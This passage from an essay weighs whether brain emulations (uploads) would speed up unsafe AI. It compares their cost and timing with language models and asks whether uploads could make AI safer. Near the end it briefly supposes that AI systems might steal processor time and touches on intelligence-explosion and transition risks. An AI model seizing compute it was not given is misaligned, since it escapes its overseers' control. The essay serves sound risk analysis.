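The essay calls such results "partial brain emulations", a term that would cover even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, which couldn't think or speak. The author believes that AI developers are better than emulation researchers at turning such findings into powerful systems. If unsafe AI could wipe out humanity, anything that speeds it up is dangerous. The author accepts that a finished upload might be very useful, but thinks a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem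 will do harm, and that most projects will end up in that range.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology would make this worse. If researchers knew the wiring of a brain area but not how its synapses change, they could train the missing rules until the whole system performed well on some task. The result might be clever, but it would no longer have learned in a human way, and people had reason to trust an upload because it worked like a human being.

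Bostrom had a similar worry about neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Bostrom considered it less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and therefore harder to give the right goals.

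The best reply is that neuroscience now contributes little to AI. Even the essay's author thinks few ideas have passed from brain research to AI, but attributes this to neuroscience not having discovered enough yet. The 2026 post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be off by a factor of hundreds for the effect to reach a year. Mapping brains may also be less risky than working out their learning rules, and the essay's author tentatively accepts this exception.

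Hardware dependence doesn't reduce this danger, because a learning rule copied from the brain could run on the computers AI developers already use, without the petabytes needed to store one person's synapses.

### Will uploads matter if AI comes first?

The 2026 post is more dismissive, arguing that uploads will play little part in the transition to advanced AI because they will arrive too late and cost too much.

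The argument about timing depends mostly on how long the physical work takes. To scan one human brain in a year, researchers would need about 16,000 fast microscopes, and nobody has yet built that many. They would also need to know how synapses change over hours and days, which current methods can't observe in enough detail in a living brain. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, long before human emulation. Even with AGI's help, emulation would probably take about another year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and researchers would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it.

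Uploads compare even worse with language models on cost. The 20,000 H100s that run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 H100s each. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours at $40,000 or more an hour. The upload's memo would cost over a million times as much, and there is no evidence that it would be better by anything like that factor.

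AI would also benefit far more from a hardware overhang. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a starting point of 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times faster than people, and suggests that better software could turn them into 30 million systems that are more capable. These figures are speculative, but an owner who wanted a large, fast workforce would have little reason to choose a few hundred uploads running at roughly human speed.

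Cost matters much less when somebody wants one particular person, as the interrogation example shows. A dictator might insist on being succeeded by a copy of himself, and a family might pay to keep a relative alive. As noted in the post, any case for emulations has to rest on something that specifically requires a human. The post is mainly about whether emulations could make AI safer, and doesn't cover whether they could do harm.

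The argument is also weaker if simplified emulations work. An emulation that ran on fifteen H100s would need about as much hardware as a single copy of a leading language model. The author still expects purpose-built AI to outcompete emulations, because evolution had to build the brain from living cells and much of the brain does things that abstract thought doesn't need.

Lastly, governments might agree to halt AI development. Emulations would then face less competition, which the author considers the strongest case for investing in them. The author estimates about a 1 percent chance that the world both agrees on a halt and finds emulations useful. That estimate comes from multiplying several guesses, so it mostly reflects one person's scepticism.

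If AI comes first, it will change computer security before any upload exists. Either defenders will have learned to protect their processors from AI systems, or AI systems will be able to steal processor time easily. In the second case, a detailed upload would compete for stolen hardware with AI systems that need about a thousandth as much.

### Could uploads be the safer path?

Some researchers want uploads to come before advanced AI because uploads could help make AI safe. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad, who thinks that unlimited funding might produce human uploads before 2040. The plan would speed up AI safety work by uploading researchers and running them faster. People might also have better reasons to trust an upload than a language model, since the upload would start with a human's values.

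In a related argument, Salamon says that people know roughly what to expect from a human mind, so they could prepare rules and safeguards before the first upload existed. Salamon also suggests that copies of one person might cooperate more easily than rival teams do, which could reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race.

Bostrom was less sure. *Superintelligence 27*, a study guide to his book, summarizes his objections. Humans are often not very nice, and an emulation good enough to do useful work might still be too inaccurate to keep the original person's values. Uploads would also probably build AI, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. He thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer, and the second might also go better if fast-thinking uploads were in charge, but he found the total effect unclear. The guide also questions whether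 a transition to emulations would be slower than one to AI, since progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt.

Detailed emulations would make the plan very expensive. For the price of one upload, a government could hire about 275 human researchers at $200 an hour each. Those researchers couldn't always replace one person who thinks five times faster, because some problems require a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. But this justifies a handful of exceptional uploads more easily than a large research institute.

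The plan may also need more detail than the five-compartment model includes. One participant in the davidad discussion sees about a 70 percent chance that proteins in the neurons' membranes will be a major obstacle. These proteins determine how a neuron responds to signals, and scientists would have to measure how much of each type, perhaps dozens in all, is present throughout the brain. Storing one byte for each of 24 types at every synapse would add about 4 petabytes, roughly doubling the memory for each upload, unless researchers could reduce the measurements to a few numbers.

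A simplified emulation would solve the cost problem, but it would be harder to trust. According to the 2026 post, even slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could alter an upload's emotions and personality, much as years of drug use can alter a person's. The researchers would have to find out whether the cheaper version still had the original person's values before they gave it any control over AI. They would also have to guard it more closely than a detailed upload, because a thief could run it on two servers.
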